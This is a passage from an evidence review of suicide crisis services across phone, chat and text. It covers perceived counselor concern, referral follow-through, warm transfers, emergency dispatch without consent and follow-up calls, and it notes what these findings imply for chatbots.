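*Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Suicide.ca, Quebec's Digital Suicide Prevention Strategy Platform* provides some evidence of such a bias. Of 259 suicidal users who filled in a survey, 82.6% said they felt better, calmer or more relaxed. Counselors, who recorded their impressions of 4,573 conversations, thought the user felt better in 56% of them and were unsure in 34%. The gap is about what one would expect if mostly satisfied users answered the survey, although the counselors may have been cautious because it is hard to tell from typed messages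 how someone feels.

### Feeling that the counselor cares

In the Crisis Text Line data, the outcomes were most strongly linked to whether texters agreed that the counselor was genuinely concerned for them. Those who agreed had about 24 times the odds of finding the conversation helpful and 7 times the odds of feeling more hopeful. Of those who strongly agreed, 98.1% found the conversation helpful, compared with 14.5% of those who strongly disagreed. In the Lifeline chats, the outcomes were also most strongly linked to feeling that the counselor cared and understood, or to agreeing with the counselor on plans.

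An odds ratio of 24 is suspiciously large. Texters answered both questions in the same short survey, and someone who liked the conversation would probably say yes to both, so the questions may largely measure one overall impression. Unlike the phone interviews, the text survey included no outcome other than opinions of the conversation, and nobody contacted these texters again.

Texters also judge a counselor's concern only from the text on the screen. Crisis Text Line's *Spotlight on Genuine Concern in Text-based Crisis Conversations* reports that texters were more likely to perceive concern when counselors matched their message length, pace, formality and emotional intensity, and when the counselors' language was positive but varied. A language model can do most of this easily. Nobody in these studies used a chatbot, but if the same links hold for chatbots, one could be rated highly for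 concern without making anyone safer.

High helpfulness ratings don't reliably indicate safety, as the youngest texters' reports show. Compared with texters aged 14 to 24, those under 14 had 1.47 times the odds of finding the conversation helpful. But among suicidal texters, the youngest had 1.56 times the odds of reporting that they felt more suicidal at the end. A service that measured only helpfulness would miss this and conclude that it was doing especially well with these children.

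The most distressed texters also benefited less. Among suicidal texters with marked symptoms of depression, 49.7% felt less suicidal afterwards, compared with 64.3% of those without. Of suicidal texters who had more than ten conversations in the year, 10.3% felt more suicidal after the one in the study, compared with 3.9% of those who had texted only once. People with persistent problems have more reason to keep texting, so heavy use may not be what made them feel worse. But the difference suggests that another conversation of the same kind may not be what they need, and Gould and colleagues recommend finding better ways to connect the most distressed texters with further care.

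### Can training improve a chat?

The Dutch helpline 113 Suicide Prevention tried to improve its results by teaching its chat counselors *motivational interviewing*, a counseling style for people who are torn about a decision. The counselor avoids pressure and encourages the person to voice their own reasons for change, which practitioners call *change talk*. For example, if someone fears being hospitalized against their will but also believes that treatment could help, the counselor might ask what would get better if the treatment worked.

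Janssen and colleagues compared chats by the same 55 counselors before and after the training. At first, they used the helpline's usual method, in which counselors build rapport, clarify the person's story, set a goal, work on it and close the conversation. The counselors then attended two workshops lasting about seven hours in total, with optional coaching afterwards. Before and after their chat, the 756 chatters in the study rated nine statements about their state of mind from 1 to 7.

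Chatters improved on every measure. Their urge to kill themselves fell by about 1.5 points from a little over 5, and their hopelessness fell by a similar amount. But people who chatted before the training improved just as much as those who chatted after it. The difference in suicidal urges between the methods was 0.03 points (confidence interval −0.23 to 0.30), so any benefit that the study missed must be small.

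This may reflect the course more than motivational interviewing itself. Counselors learned the techniques, and 93% of their responses fitted the method, but change talk made up less than half of what chatters said about changing or not changing, compared with a benchmark of 78% from other settings. Chat is slow, and people in crisis need to vent before they can think about reasons to live, so there may have been too little time left for that. Janssen and colleagues also suggest that a single conversation with someone in such distress may not be able to achieve much more.

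The trial has a comparison group but no random assignment. All the chats with the usual method came first, in a different season. The 756 people in the analysis are unlikely to be typical of the 14,419 who visited the helpline during the study, because they had to reach a participating counselor, chat for at least 20 minutes and fill in the second questionnaire. The results don't contradict the randomized trial of suicide intervention training on US phone lines, because that trial tested a different course and the Dutch counselors already had 32 hours of training in a structured method.

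When counselors listen and when they turn to problem solving may matter more than which school of counseling they follow. Cox, Wojcik and colleagues (2021), in *How the helping process unfolds for clients in suicidal crises*, coded every counselor message in 269 chats with suicidal adults as either active listening or problem solving. In the 202 chats that ended with the crisis resolved, counselors began mostly by listening and gradually moved to problem solving. In the other 67, they began the same way but later turned back toward listening. The overall mix was almost the same, with 37% problem solving in resolved chats and 33% in unresolved ones.

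This could help explain why studies that score a whole conversation disagree about whether listening or problem solving works better. But as in the monitored calls, counselors may have gone back to listening when people refused their suggestions, and coders counted turning down a referral as one sign that a crisis was unresolved. For a chatbot, the safest inference is that suggestions should come after some listening, and that a good opening message is weak evidence of how the rest of the conversation will go.

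### Comparing phone, chat and text

Phone calls seem to do best, since 97.7% of suicidal Lifeline callers said the call helped, compared with 86.5% of texters and 66.8% of chatters. All of these callers and almost 84% of the chatters were suicidal, so milder problems can't explain why callers gave better ratings than chatters. Most texters were not suicidal, which may partly explain why they also gave better ratings than chatters.

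But callers and texters were asked different questions. Callers could answer "a little", which counts as helped. Texters could only answer yes or no, and someone who was helped a little might well choose no. If only "a lot" counts as helped, the figure for phone calls falls to 71.7%, below the figure for texts.

Callers also answered questions from an interviewer who had crisis counseling experience and was paying them for the interview, while chatters and texters filled in an automated form. People find it harder to tell a friendly interviewer that a call was useless. Callers answered about two weeks after the call, while chatters and texters answered immediately after the conversation. Results vary even among phone services. In interviews with 155 users of the Veterans Crisis Line, about 82% said it had helped, which is lower than the figure for Crisis Text Line.

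It is hard to say whether people who write to crisis lines are in more danger than people who call. Silent monitors identified about 23% of Lifeline callers as suicidal on the day of the call or the day before, far below the share among chatters. But every chatter answered a written question about suicidal thoughts before the chat began, while phone counselors often failed to ask, so the true difference is probably smaller.

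People also choose how they make contact, so phone and text lines would have different users even if they were equally good. About three-quarters of the texters who gave their age were under 25, while the phone interviews covered only adults. In *Experiences and Perceptions of Crisis Text Services*, one young adult with suicidal thoughts, who hated phone calls and would never have called a hotline, liked being able to proofread a message and to stop without feeling guilty about hanging up. Another felt freer to talk because the counselor would not know where to send emergency services. People who turn to a chatbot in a crisis have also chosen to write, and some may have the same reasons. A crisis line they can text might help them more than a phone number, which would be of little use.

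## Which referrals people follow

Many callers do not act on the referral they get. Gould, Munfakh and colleagues (*National Suicide Prevention Lifeline*, 2012) interviewed 654 callers about two weeks after a Lifeline counselor had referred them to a service and asked whether they had used it.

Sixteen centers in 14 states recruited the callers in 2006 and 2007. Of the 654, 376 had been suicidal when they called and 278 had been in some other crisis. Counselors told the researchers which services they had recommended, but the data on whether callers used those services depend on the callers' memories. The researchers interviewed 52.5% of the eligible callers whom counselors had counted. Some of the others refused, some couldn't be reached, and some never heard about the study because the counselor didn't mention it. If these people were less likely to contact a service, the true rates are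 lower than the reported ones.

### Known and new providers

| Referral to | Suicidal callers who followed it | Other callers who followed it |
|---|---|---|
| A current or earlier mental health provider | 68.1% | 64.3% |
| Emergency services | 46.0% | 35.0% |
| A telephone service | 30.0% | 26.2% |
| A helper outside mental health, such as a family doctor or a member of the clergy | 29.2% | 22.0% |
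| Social services | 20.0% | 29.2% |
| A new mental health provider | 14.3% | 17.6% |

Suicidal callers were nearly five times as likely to go back to a provider they knew as to try a new one. Yet counselors referred 154 of them to a new provider and only 91 to a current or earlier one, so callers were least likely to follow the most common kind of mental health referral.

The figure for telephone services is the closest match to a chatbot giving someone a hotline number. Counselors referred 132 suicidal callers to a telephone service, and of the 130 whose follow-through is known, 39 (30%) used it. That rate could be too high for chatbots, because these callers had just phoned a stranger for help, which many chatbot users may be unwilling to do. It could also be too low, because someone who has just talked to a counselor has less need of another phone line.

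Of the 151 suicidal callers who did not follow their mental health referral, 38 went to a comparable service instead. Counting them raises the share who used mental health care after a referral from 35.7% to 51.9%. Gould and colleagues suggest that counselors may have made these callers more open to treatment in general. But many callers already had a therapist, and some would have gone to an appointment that week without the call.

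### Treatment, insurance and risk

The largest difference by far was between callers already in treatment and those who weren't. Among callers with a mental health referral, 76.7% of those in treatment at the time of the call later used a mental health service, compared with 26.1% of those who weren't. For suicidal callers, the figures were 77.9% and 24.1%.

Insurance mattered less. Among insured callers, 57.4% used a service, compared with 40.0% of uninsured callers. The gap was clear among callers who were not suicidal (59.6% and 35.6%), but among suicidal callers it was smaller (56.0% and 43.4%) and could be due to chance.

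Callers in more danger were not clearly more likely to get care. Of the suicidal callers with a plan, 55.2% used a service, compared with 50.0% of those without a plan, and the rates were almost the same for callers with and without earlier attempts. Gender, age, ethnicity and depression made no clear difference either. A counselor therefore can't assume that the callers who most need a referral are the most likely to use it.

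### Two figures of 35%

Gould's 2007 study of suicidal callers, *An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 2*, is known for finding that only 35% followed a new mental health referral. In 2012, the rate for all mental health referrals was 35.0%. Gould and colleagues called the two results nearly identical, but the 2007 figure covers only new referrals.

*Hotline Evaluation and Linkage Project Category II* (Kalafat, Gould and Munfakh, 2005) breaks down the earlier figure, which covers 151 suicidal callers whom counselors had referred to a new mental health service. Within two to three weeks, 34 of them (22.5%) had been to at least one appointment and another 19 (12.6%) had made one but not attended. The 2012 figure combines suicidal callers with others, and new providers with ones the callers already knew. Counting only suicidal callers and new providers, as the earlier study did, lowers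 it to 14.3%.

Part of the remaining gap may come from how the researchers counted upcoming appointments. The earlier study counted them as follow-through. Gould and colleagues (2012) did not say whether they did, but they treated callers still waiting for a service to call back as not having used it. If only completed appointments count, the earlier rate is 22.5%, and the difference between that and 14.3% is barely within what chance could explain. The earlier study also reached only 35% of its suicidal callers, and those it reached had been at lower risk than the rest.

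Both studies stopped counting after a few weeks, which is little time to find a therapist. When Gould tracked students after a school suicide screening program, 70% had followed through within two years, but only a quarter of those who sought treatment had done so in the first month. Someone in a suicidal crisis can't safely wait that long, so the low early rates matter even if some callers get care later.

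### What 100 callers would do

Referring suicidal callers back to providers they already see could almost triple the number who follow through. Suppose a counselor refers 100 suicidal callers to new providers. At the rate of 14.3%, about 14 will follow through. Now suppose the counselor first asks whether they are in treatment, and about 49 are, as in Gould's sample. If the counselor refers these 49 back to their own providers, 68.1% of them, or 33.4 people, will follow through. If the other 51 are referred to new providers, 14.3% of them, or 7.3 people, will follow through, for a total of about 41.

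Some of the 27 additional people would have received care without the counselor. Callers with a therapist have already found one they can afford and tolerate, and many probably had an appointment booked before they called. Attending it counts as following the referral even if the counselor's advice didn't influence them. Counselors also chose whom to send where, and a caller referred to a new provider despite having a therapist may have fallen out with that therapist.

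In the extreme case, the counselor's choice would have no effect on who gets care. At the rates that Gould and colleagues found, 38 of the 49 callers in treatment and 12 of the other 51 would use some mental health service whatever the counselor recommended, or about 50 people in total. If the counselor had recommended only new providers, 14 of these 50 would count as having followed the referral. The other 36 would have found care elsewhere, many of them with their usual therapist. The benefit of sending people back to a provider they know is probably between zero and 27 people per hundred, but these data can't show where in that range it falls.

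About a third of the suicidal callers who were in treatment and used a service saw a new provider. That is roughly 31 of the 122 suicidal callers in treatment, or 25%. Among suicidal callers who were not in treatment, 24% saw any provider at all. So people in treatment don't seem to have been much more willing to start with someone new, and they did better mainly because they had a provider to go back to.

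A chatbot could find out whether a person already has a therapist by asking one question, so it makes sense to ask even if the benefit is small. The answer may often be yes. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, most of the people who had turned to AI for support were already in clinical care. Some of them may have turned to a chatbot because that care was going badly, so it would also make sense to ask whether they want to go back.

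### Why callers did not go

Of the callers with a mental health referral, 195 had not used a mental health service by the time of the interview. Forty-three of these, or 22%, did not remember getting the referral, and 11 were waiting for a service to call them back. The interviewers asked the remaining 141 for their reasons, and callers could give more than one.

| Reason for not using a service | Suicidal callers | Other callers | All |
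|---|---|---|---|
| Thought the problem was not serious or needed no treatment | 50.6% | 57.1% | 53.2% |
| Cost or insurance | 41.2% | 23.2% | 34.0% |
| Personal reasons, such as being too busy or losing the number | 29.4% | 33.9% | 31.2% |
| Distrust, bad experiences or stigma | 31.8% | 28.6% | 30.5% |
| Other practical obstacles, such as waiting lists or transport | 23.5% | 30.4% | 26.2% |

The most common reason covers callers who expected the problem to pass, those who wanted to handle it themselves or with help from people they knew, and those who no longer felt they needed help. Some in the last group may have been right, since the call itself could have been enough. Others may have mistaken a calmer week for the end of the problem, which is a risk because suicidal thoughts return in about four in ten callers.

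Among suicidal callers, this reason was only slightly more common than cost, and the difference could be due to chance. Suicidal callers also mentioned cost far more often than other callers did, although about two-thirds of each group had insurance. Insurance evidently doesn't remove the problem of cost, because a policy may not cover therapy or may leave the patient with a large share of the bill.

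Each of these reasons calls for a different response. A written reminder could help people who forgot the referral or lost the number, but it won't persuade someone who thinks their problem is not serious. Someone without insurance needs a free or cheap service. Gould and colleagues conclude that counselors should respect callers' wish to manage on their own while trying to change the attitudes that keep them from treatment. Researchers have since run experiments on *barrier reduction*, which means asking why a person would not use a service and addressing that reason before referring them.

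Research on veterans suggests that bad experiences of care can lead people to refuse a referral. The Veterans Crisis Line offers suicidal callers a referral to a suicide prevention coordinator, a staff member of the veterans' health system who arranges further care. Krishnamurti, Agha and colleagues (2023), in *Gender Differences in Connecting Veterans to Care Through the Veterans Crisis Line*, studied who turned this offer down. Callers were more likely to refuse if the counselor judged them to be at lower risk or if they had called because they were lonely. In the counselors' notes on 200 veterans, a major reason for refusing was concern about the veterans' health system, and women in particular described specific bad experiences with it. Others had got what they needed during the call or had found help elsewhere. Repeating the offer would do little for someone who is refusing because of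 how a clinic treated them.

### What medical records show

*Veterans Crisis Line Call Outcomes* (Britton, Karras and colleagues, 2023) linked calls from 599 veterans in 2019 to their records in the veterans' health system. In the month after the call, 85% had contact with health care and 79% with behavioral health care, which covers mental health and substance use. Public Health Post's *Answering the Call* gives the rates for the month before the call as roughly 60% and 43%. The average number of days with behavioral health care more than doubled, to 3.5.

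This result is much better than Gould's, but it measures something else. Britton and colleagues counted any contact with care, whether or not the counselor had recommended it. They also compared callers with themselves a month earlier, and since people tend to call when they are getting worse, some of the increase would probably have happened without the call. Finally, they could link only veterans who had given their names, which people who want to avoid the health system are unlikely to do.

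The Veterans Crisis Line also belongs to a health system that most of its callers already use, and its counselors can pass a caller's details to a coordinator inside that system. Calls from the general public to 988 have no such connection. A chatbot that gives out a hotline number is even further removed, since it usually doesn't know who the person's doctor is.

Veterans who had already used the veterans' health system followed referrals more readily too. *Veterans crisis line callers with and without prior VHA service use* (Britton and Kopacz) covers 13,444 veterans referred in 2010 and reports that earlier users made contact with the system sooner. According to Hoffberg and colleagues, 91% of them did so within seven days, compared with 71% of veterans who were new to the system. The pattern also appears after emergency dispatches, a much more forceful intervention. *Behavioral Health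 Care Use After Initiation of Emergency Dispatches During Veterans Crisis* (Britton, Bohnert and colleagues, 2025) reports that 85.9% of veterans who had used the system's behavioral care in the previous year used it again in the month after a dispatch, compared with 62.2% of those who had not.

Among newcomers to the veterans' system, 71% followed their referrals, compared with 14.3% of suicidal Lifeline callers referred to a new provider. Part of the difference may be that the veterans' system expects the person and can call them. But the comparison makes the veterans' system look better than it is, because researchers could only include people who had a medical record there. Veterans who had never used the system and still stayed away after the call are less likely to have one.

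### Young people who chat

Young people who write to a crisis service follow its advice about as often as adult callers use care after a referral. Krisenchat is a German service for people under 25, who write to trained volunteers through WhatsApp or text message. *The Impact of a Messenger-Based Psychosocial Chat Counseling Service on Further Help-Seeking* (Baldofski, Kohls and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 247 users, taken four weeks after a chat in which the counselor had recommended further help. Their average age was 17, and most were female. Of these users, 120 (48.6%) had contacted the recommended service or person.

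Contacting someone doesn't guarantee getting help. By the time of the survey, 70 users had had an appointment or a talk and another 17 had one scheduled, together 35% of the sample. Twelve had asked for an appointment and found none available. Counselors had also recommended easier steps than seeing a therapist, referring a fifth of users to their own parents and almost a quarter to a school psychologist or social worker.

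In the German survey, whom the counselor recommended made no clear difference to whether users followed the referral. This seems to conflict with the large gap between known and new providers in the US, but the survey did not record whether users already knew the person. A school psychologist might be a stranger to one pupil and a regular contact for another. With 225 users spread over six kinds of recommendation, the researchers could also have missed a moderate difference.

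Some of their reasons for not seeking help were specific to their age. Of the 127 users who had contacted no one, 41% feared how others would react, 33% were afraid their parents would find out, and 25% feared admission to a psychiatric ward. About a quarter felt they did not deserve help because their problems were their own fault. Fewer (21%) thought they could handle it alone, and only 6% felt better and no longer needed help. The survey did not offer cost as an answer, so it can't show whether money mattered less to them than to US adults.

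A referral to parents, or to a clinic that will inform them, may be useless to a teenager who is afraid of their reaction. A counselor or chatbot would first have to find out about this fear and then say truthfully what the service keeps confidential.

This survey covered only 13% of the users who had received a recommendation. Krisenchat also excluded people it considered at risk of abuse or neglect at home and those with very short chats. People who had ignored the advice had little reason to fill in a survey about it, so the rate among all users could be well below 48.6%.

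*Young People's Perceptions of Signposting in a Digital Mental Health Helpline* (Gutman, 2026) describes similar problems at The Mix, a British charity for people under 25. The 296 respondents had received 872 recommendations from its helpline. White women aged 16 to 19 who had used its webchat made the most use of them. Gutman estimates from a model that this group had used about half of the recommended services and found most of those useful. People who had written through a contact form, which brings a single reply, more often had no intention of using the recommended service. But people who want to talk something through may also choose a chat over a form, so the channel may not explain the difference.

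Most of the written comments were positive, and many respondents had learned about services they did not know existed. The complaints were about how volunteers made the recommendations. One person was struggling to get through a long list, another had received outdated numbers, and several felt the helpline was passing them on to someone else. One respondent wanted the helpline to make the referral itself, because a confused person might not do it. A chatbot that gives a list of hotlines to someone who discloses suicidal thoughts could easily cause the same frustration.

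### Did anything the counselor did help?

None of these researchers found a counselor action that reliably predicted whether people would follow a referral. In their 2012 study, Gould and colleagues did not record how counselors made referrals, so they could not compare counselors who read out a number with those who discussed the caller's doubts.

Calming callers may not be enough to get them into care. *The Veterans Crisis Line* (2024), a later analysis of the same 599 veterans' calls, found that callers whose distress or suicidal thoughts eased during the call were no more likely than others to make contact with care. The improvements were, however, associated with how many days of care they used. Since 85% of callers made contact, the analysis had little chance of detecting what kept the rest away.

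The krisenchat survey offers weak evidence about what leads users to seek further help. Those who had sought it were slightly more confident in their ability to solve problems (an average of 2.97 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.69 for the others). They also rated the chat as somewhat more helpful, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for testing many factors. When the researchers asked these users what had helped them seek further help, 44% said that they had felt encouraged, 20% that they had learned where to go, and 12.5% that they had a specific plan. Encouragement may therefore matter more than information, but the researchers did not ask this question of users who had not sought help, and those users may have felt just as encouraged.

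Working out a plan with the caller looks more promising, though the evidence is indirect. Hoffberg and colleagues report that 57.9% of the nonsuicidal callers whom Kalafat and colleagues interviewed had made an action plan with their counselor. Of these roughly 464 callers, all but 35 had carried out at least part of the plan. In the same study, only a third of callers with a new mental health referral had made or kept an appointment. A plan can include steps as easy as phoning a friend, so it is unsurprising that most callers did some of it. Still, a small step that the caller has helped choose may be a better start than a referral to an unfamiliar clinic.

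In Quebec, 42% of callers said a week later that they had done what they agreed to do, and 40.2% said they had not. Callers kept their agreement in 50.1% of cases when the counselor had more than 140 hours of phone experience, compared with 31.1% when the counselor had less. This is the clearest link between a counselor and what callers did afterwards, but the follow-up covered fewer than one caller in eleven and doesn't show what the experienced counselors did differently.

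Helpers can also make the next contact themselves instead of leaving it to the person. *Crisis Outreach, Treatment Engagement, and Outcomes after Suicide Risk Screenings* (Graupensperger, Hawrilenko and colleagues, 2025) examines people whose answers to a screening questionnaire indicated suicidal thoughts. Those the company Spring Health reached within 24 hours started treatment sooner and were more likely to stay in it. All the researchers worked for the company, and people who answer such a call may already be more willing to accept treatment.

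## Transfers, emergency dispatch and follow-up calls

A crisis line can transfer callers to another service, send help to them, or call them back later, instead of giving them a number and hoping they use it. Counselors in the 988 Lifeline network have detailed rules for what to do when a caller may be about to attempt suicide.

### The rules for imminent risk

The current rules are in the *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024), which replaced the 2007 risk assessment standards and a separate 2011 policy on imminent risk. Counselors must ask everyone who calls, chats or texts whether they have thought of suicide in the past few days and whether they have done anything to harm themselves that day. The policy's supplemental guide recommends asking within about five minutes, or within the first five to seven messages of a chat.

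A counselor may judge the risk to be imminent if the caller wants to die, intends to act and is able to. The counselor must then try to involve the caller in securing their own safety, and must choose the least invasive measure that would work. This could be a safety plan, a friend who comes over, or a *mobile crisis team* of mental health workers who travel to the caller.

Counselors may request emergency dispatch without the caller's consent only as a last resort. The caller must remain unwilling or unable to act despite the counselor's efforts, or an attempt must already be under way. If either condition holds and nothing less invasive will work, the counselor must request dispatch even without consent. A supervisor must be reachable at all hours and must review every dispatch afterwards, ideally within 72 hours, to see whether a gentler approach could have worked.

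These rules still leave much to the counselor's judgment. In *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?*, Drapeau (2024) points out that the Lifeline has not defined how close an attempt must be for the risk to count as imminent, and that two counselors may assess the same caller differently. Drapeau directs research at Vibrant Emotional Health, the nonprofit that runs the Lifeline. Among four centers in 2007, one sent emergency services on 0.5% of its Lifeline calls and another on 8.5%. Differences between callers may explain some of this gap, but probably not all of it.

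### What counselors did when the risk was imminent

Gould, Lake and colleagues (2016), in *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline*, studied how counselors applied the earlier policy, which had the same order of priorities. They asked counselors at eight centers to fill in a form after every call from someone they judged to be at imminent risk. Between February and September 2012, 132 counselors reported on 491 such calls.

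On 76.4% of the calls, the caller agreed to at least one step to stay safe. Most often, callers did something themselves, such as making a safety plan (43.6%). Others accepted a follow-up call (28.9%) or let someone they knew help keep them safe (25.5%). Counselors sent emergency services with the caller's agreement on 19.1% of calls and without it on 24.6%. Some callers agreed to one step and refused another, so these categories overlap.

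On 39.1% of calls, the risk fell enough that the caller did not need emergency services. On 188 of these 192 calls, the caller had agreed to something less invasive. About 57% of all calls ended without emergency services, close to Gould's estimate that counselors can steady perhaps 60% of such callers. But the 57% includes 86 calls in which the counselor did not report that the risk had fallen far enough. On 26 of those, the caller had agreed to go to a hospital alone or with someone they knew.

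Counselors also rated how engaged the caller was with them, and this rating was strongly linked to how the call ended.

| Outcome of the call | Caller moderately or very engaged (351 calls) | Caller little or not engaged (121 calls) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caller agreed to a step to stay safe | 87.2% | 49.6% | 9.17 |
| Counselor acted without consent | 18.2% | 53.7% | 0.18 |
| Risk fell enough without emergency services | 47.3% | 19.0% | 4.24 |

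The odds ratios come from a model that accounts for differences between centers and between counselors, so they don't exactly match the percentages. Engagement still predicted all three outcomes after Gould and colleagues adjusted for whether the caller was intoxicated, had an attempt in progress, had strong reasons for dying or had a sense of purpose.

However, the odds ratio of 9 overstates what a counselor can achieve by building rapport. Counselors rated engagement after the call, when they already knew how it had ended, and they were unlikely to rate someone who had just refused every suggestion as engaged. Some callers may also have been too ill or too intent on suicide to talk, whatever the counselor did. The finding supports trying to win the caller's cooperation first, but it can't show how many dispatches better counseling would have prevented.

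The counselor's experience also seems to matter. Volunteers acted without consent on 42.7% of their imminent-risk calls, compared with 23.7% for paid staff. Volunteers answered calls for an average of 6.6 hours a week and staff for 28.5, and counselors who worked more hours were less likely to act without consent. With practice, counselors may learn other ways to lower the risk, or they may become too comfortable with it. We can't tell which from this study, because nobody contacted the callers afterwards.

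### How a warm transfer works

Many people in a mental health crisis call 911, although a crisis counselor may suit them better than a police officer. In 2024, Washington State tested transfers from 911 to 988 with three pairs of centers. The Washington State Department of Health's *Mental Health Crisis Call Diversion Initiative* (2025) describes the steps. The 911 operator first checks that the call is suitable and asks whether the caller would like to talk to a 988 counselor. If the caller agrees, the operator phones the partner center while the caller stays on the line. Before handing over the call, the operator tells the counselor the caller's name, what the crisis is and what anyone has done about it so far.

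The caller therefore doesn't have to dial again, and the counselor already knows the basics. In Spokane, the counselor also received an electronic report from the 911 system. At another center, 988 counselors sat in the same building as the 911 operators. Other places have since adopted similar arrangements. The National Association of Counties' *911 and Behavioral Health Brief* (2026) describes one in Boone County, Missouri, where operators check each call against a transfer protocol before connecting the caller to a 988 specialist.

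A 988 counselor usually contacts 911 because someone is in immediate danger. In its standard for 911 and 988, NENA (2025), the professional association for 911, says the counselor should pass on information including any known part of the address, the caller's phone number, why the counselor considers the risk imminent, anything that affects the responders' safety, and whether the caller has agreed to the contact. The counselor should also give 911 a callback number.

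When a counselor sends a mobile crisis team or an ambulance, they have to support the person until someone arrives. The Lifeline's guide suggests staying on the line until the counselor knows the responders are there. If that isn't possible, the counselor can check with the 911 center, the emergency room or the mobile team, or call the person back. Centers must confirm that responders reached the person after every emergency dispatch. They must also confirm this when they send a mobile team without the person's consent or to someone still at imminent risk. If the responders didn't find the person, the counselor can contact a relative or therapist, or ask the police to keep checking.

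The 911 standard strongly advises against cold transfers, in which the first helper drops off without speaking to the next one, but local practice is looser. Under a draft procedure from Cal OES, California's emergency services office, the 911 operator tells callers to stay on the line and to contact 988 directly if they get cut off. The operator may attempt a warm transfer "when possible". A chatbot could easily take the same precaution of telling users what to do if the connection drops.

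### Dropped and failed transfers

Hardly anyone has measured how many callers are lost during a transfer. The Washington pilot transferred 4,784 calls from 911 to counselors between February and December 2024, and only 68 (1.42%) went back to 911. This suggests that the operators chose suitable calls, but it isn't a failure rate because it leaves out callers who hung up while waiting for a counselor. Staff reported trouble with the technology and logistics of transfers, and electronic reports did not always reach the counselors. Some callers felt stigmatized when the operator offered them mental health support.

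MindSite News' *Chicago Research Team Working to Help 988 and 911 Work Better Together* reports that some calls can't be transferred between the two systems. The 911 standard directs centers to plan for calls that disconnect during a transfer and to have a backup if the transfer fails, but these plans don't show how often calls disconnect or transfers fail.

The closest available figures are for people who called 988 directly and never got through. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Georgia 988 crisis line sees spike in dropped calls* reports that the share of abandoned calls in Georgia reached 18% in 2025, against a state limit of 3%, after the company running the line stopped using a subcontractor that had staffed it. Georgia later stopped counting calls that ended within 30 seconds or went to a national backup center, which lowered the reported rate without helping any caller. Healthbeat's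 *When suicidal calls come in, who answers?* (2026) reports that the average wait in December 2025 was one second for callers from Mississippi and 74 seconds for callers from Virginia. A helper who stays on the line during a warm transfer would notice such a delay and could keep the caller company, while someone who has only been given the number would wait alone.

Emergency dispatches often fail too. Between October 2019 and September 2023, the centers that reported dispatch data to Vibrant sent emergency services for 38,759 calls. Responders could not locate the person in 5,578 of these cases, about one in seven. One likely reason is that 988, unlike 911, does not track callers to a specific location, partly to protect their privacy.

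Centers also often don't find out what happened. In *Third-party callers to the national suicide prevention lifeline*, Gould, Lake and colleagues (2022) followed up 45 cases in which a counselor had contacted emergency services about a person whom someone else had called about. The center knew in 36 cases that responders had set out and in only 20 that they had found the person. It knew in ten cases that they had taken the person to a hospital, and in one of these that the hospital had admitted the person. The data are from 2016 to 2018, before the current duty to confirm contact, so centers may know more today. Still, a chatbot that displays a number will know far less about what happened than a crisis center with a direct line to 911.

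### Should counselors send help without consent?

Opponents of involuntary dispatch argue that it can lead to a confrontation with the police or a forced hospital stay, and that people who know this will stop calling. Trans Lifeline, a peer support hotline for transgender people, calls for an end to all interventions without consent in *The Problem With 988* (2024), a report that draws mainly on the experiences of people who sought help. Jess Stohlmann-Rainey, a former crisis line director, told Mad in America, a website critical of psychiatry, that the 2022 version of the 988 Lifeline's policy dropped the term "active rescue" but was "not that different" in practice.

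In a 2023 poll of 5,052 US adults that Drapeau cites, 41% were concerned that the police would come if they used 988, 40% that they would have to go to a hospital and 23% that they might end up in jail. The Lifeline has long acknowledged in its policy that involuntary interventions can be traumatizing and may deter people from seeking help again. But the poll does not show how many people in a crisis decided not to call.

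These fears exaggerate how common involuntary dispatch is. In the data that Drapeau analyzed, 2.0% of calls led to an emergency dispatch, and about 0.8% led to one recorded as involuntary. The true share could be somewhat higher, because the records don't show whether people responders couldn't locate had consented. Centers also chose whether to report and used different definitions. Even a rate of 0.8% would mean over 100,000 involuntary dispatches among the 15.8 million calls that KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026) reports since July 2022.

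Vibrant Emotional Health's *Why might the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline utilize any sort of intervention that may involve police* (2022) defends dispatch by arguing that suicidal distress impairs decision-making, and that psychosis, alcohol or drugs can impair it further. A refusal made in that state may not reflect what the person would want a week later. In the silent monitoring study by Mishara and colleagues, eight of 33 callers with an attempt in progress changed their minds during the call.

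The same study suggests that counselors can be too reluctant to send emergency services. Monitors knew of counselors sending them to only six of the 33 callers. In another 19 cases, the monitors neither heard the caller change their mind nor learned of a dispatch. These findings led the Lifeline to write its first policy on imminent risk. In the 2012 data, emergency services were sent on 76.8% of calls with an attempt in progress. The two studies collected their data differently, but the gap is large enough to suggest that counselors had become more willing to send help.

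Neither side can show how dispatch affects people afterwards. Evaluations of 988 should examine the outcomes of dispatch and whether they differ by race or gender, according to 2021 slides from the National Academies. The study of veterans after emergency dispatches is slightly reassuring because most of them used behavioral health care in the following month. But some of that care may have been the hospital stay that the dispatch led to, and the study doesn't show whether the veterans would call a crisis line again.

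The case for overriding a refusal is strongest when an attempt is under way and the person may soon be unable to call back. It is weaker when the counselor is predicting an attempt, because suicidal intent can rise and fall within hours and nobody can forecast it well. Counselors had not established that an attempt was in progress on 74 of the 121 calls in 2012 on which they sent emergency services without consent. Some of those callers may have been minutes from an attempt. But centers and counselors differ so much in how often they override callers that some of these dispatches were probably avoidable. Mobile crisis teams and more experienced counselors seem the most promising ways to avoid them. It is even harder to say whether a chatbot, which may not know where its user is, should ever request a dispatch.

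### What callers say about follow-up calls

Because suicidal thoughts often return after a crisis call, some centers call people back. In a 2015 review, 122 of 134 centers offered some kind of follow-up, according to the 988 Lifeline's *Research and Evaluation* page. The National Suicide Prevention Lifeline's *Crisis Center Guidance* (2022) sets out preliminary requirements for these calls. Counselors should ask everyone who has had suicidal thoughts in the past 24 hours for permission to contact them again. People who agree should get at least two follow-up contacts, the first usually within 24 to 72 hours. If the person doesn't answer, the counselor should try at least three times.

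During the call, the counselor asks how the person is, reassesses the risk, and goes through the safety plan. If the person felt suicidal but didn't use the plan, they work out why together and revise the plan. The counselor also helps the person connect with other services, which gives someone who never acted on a referral another chance to do so.

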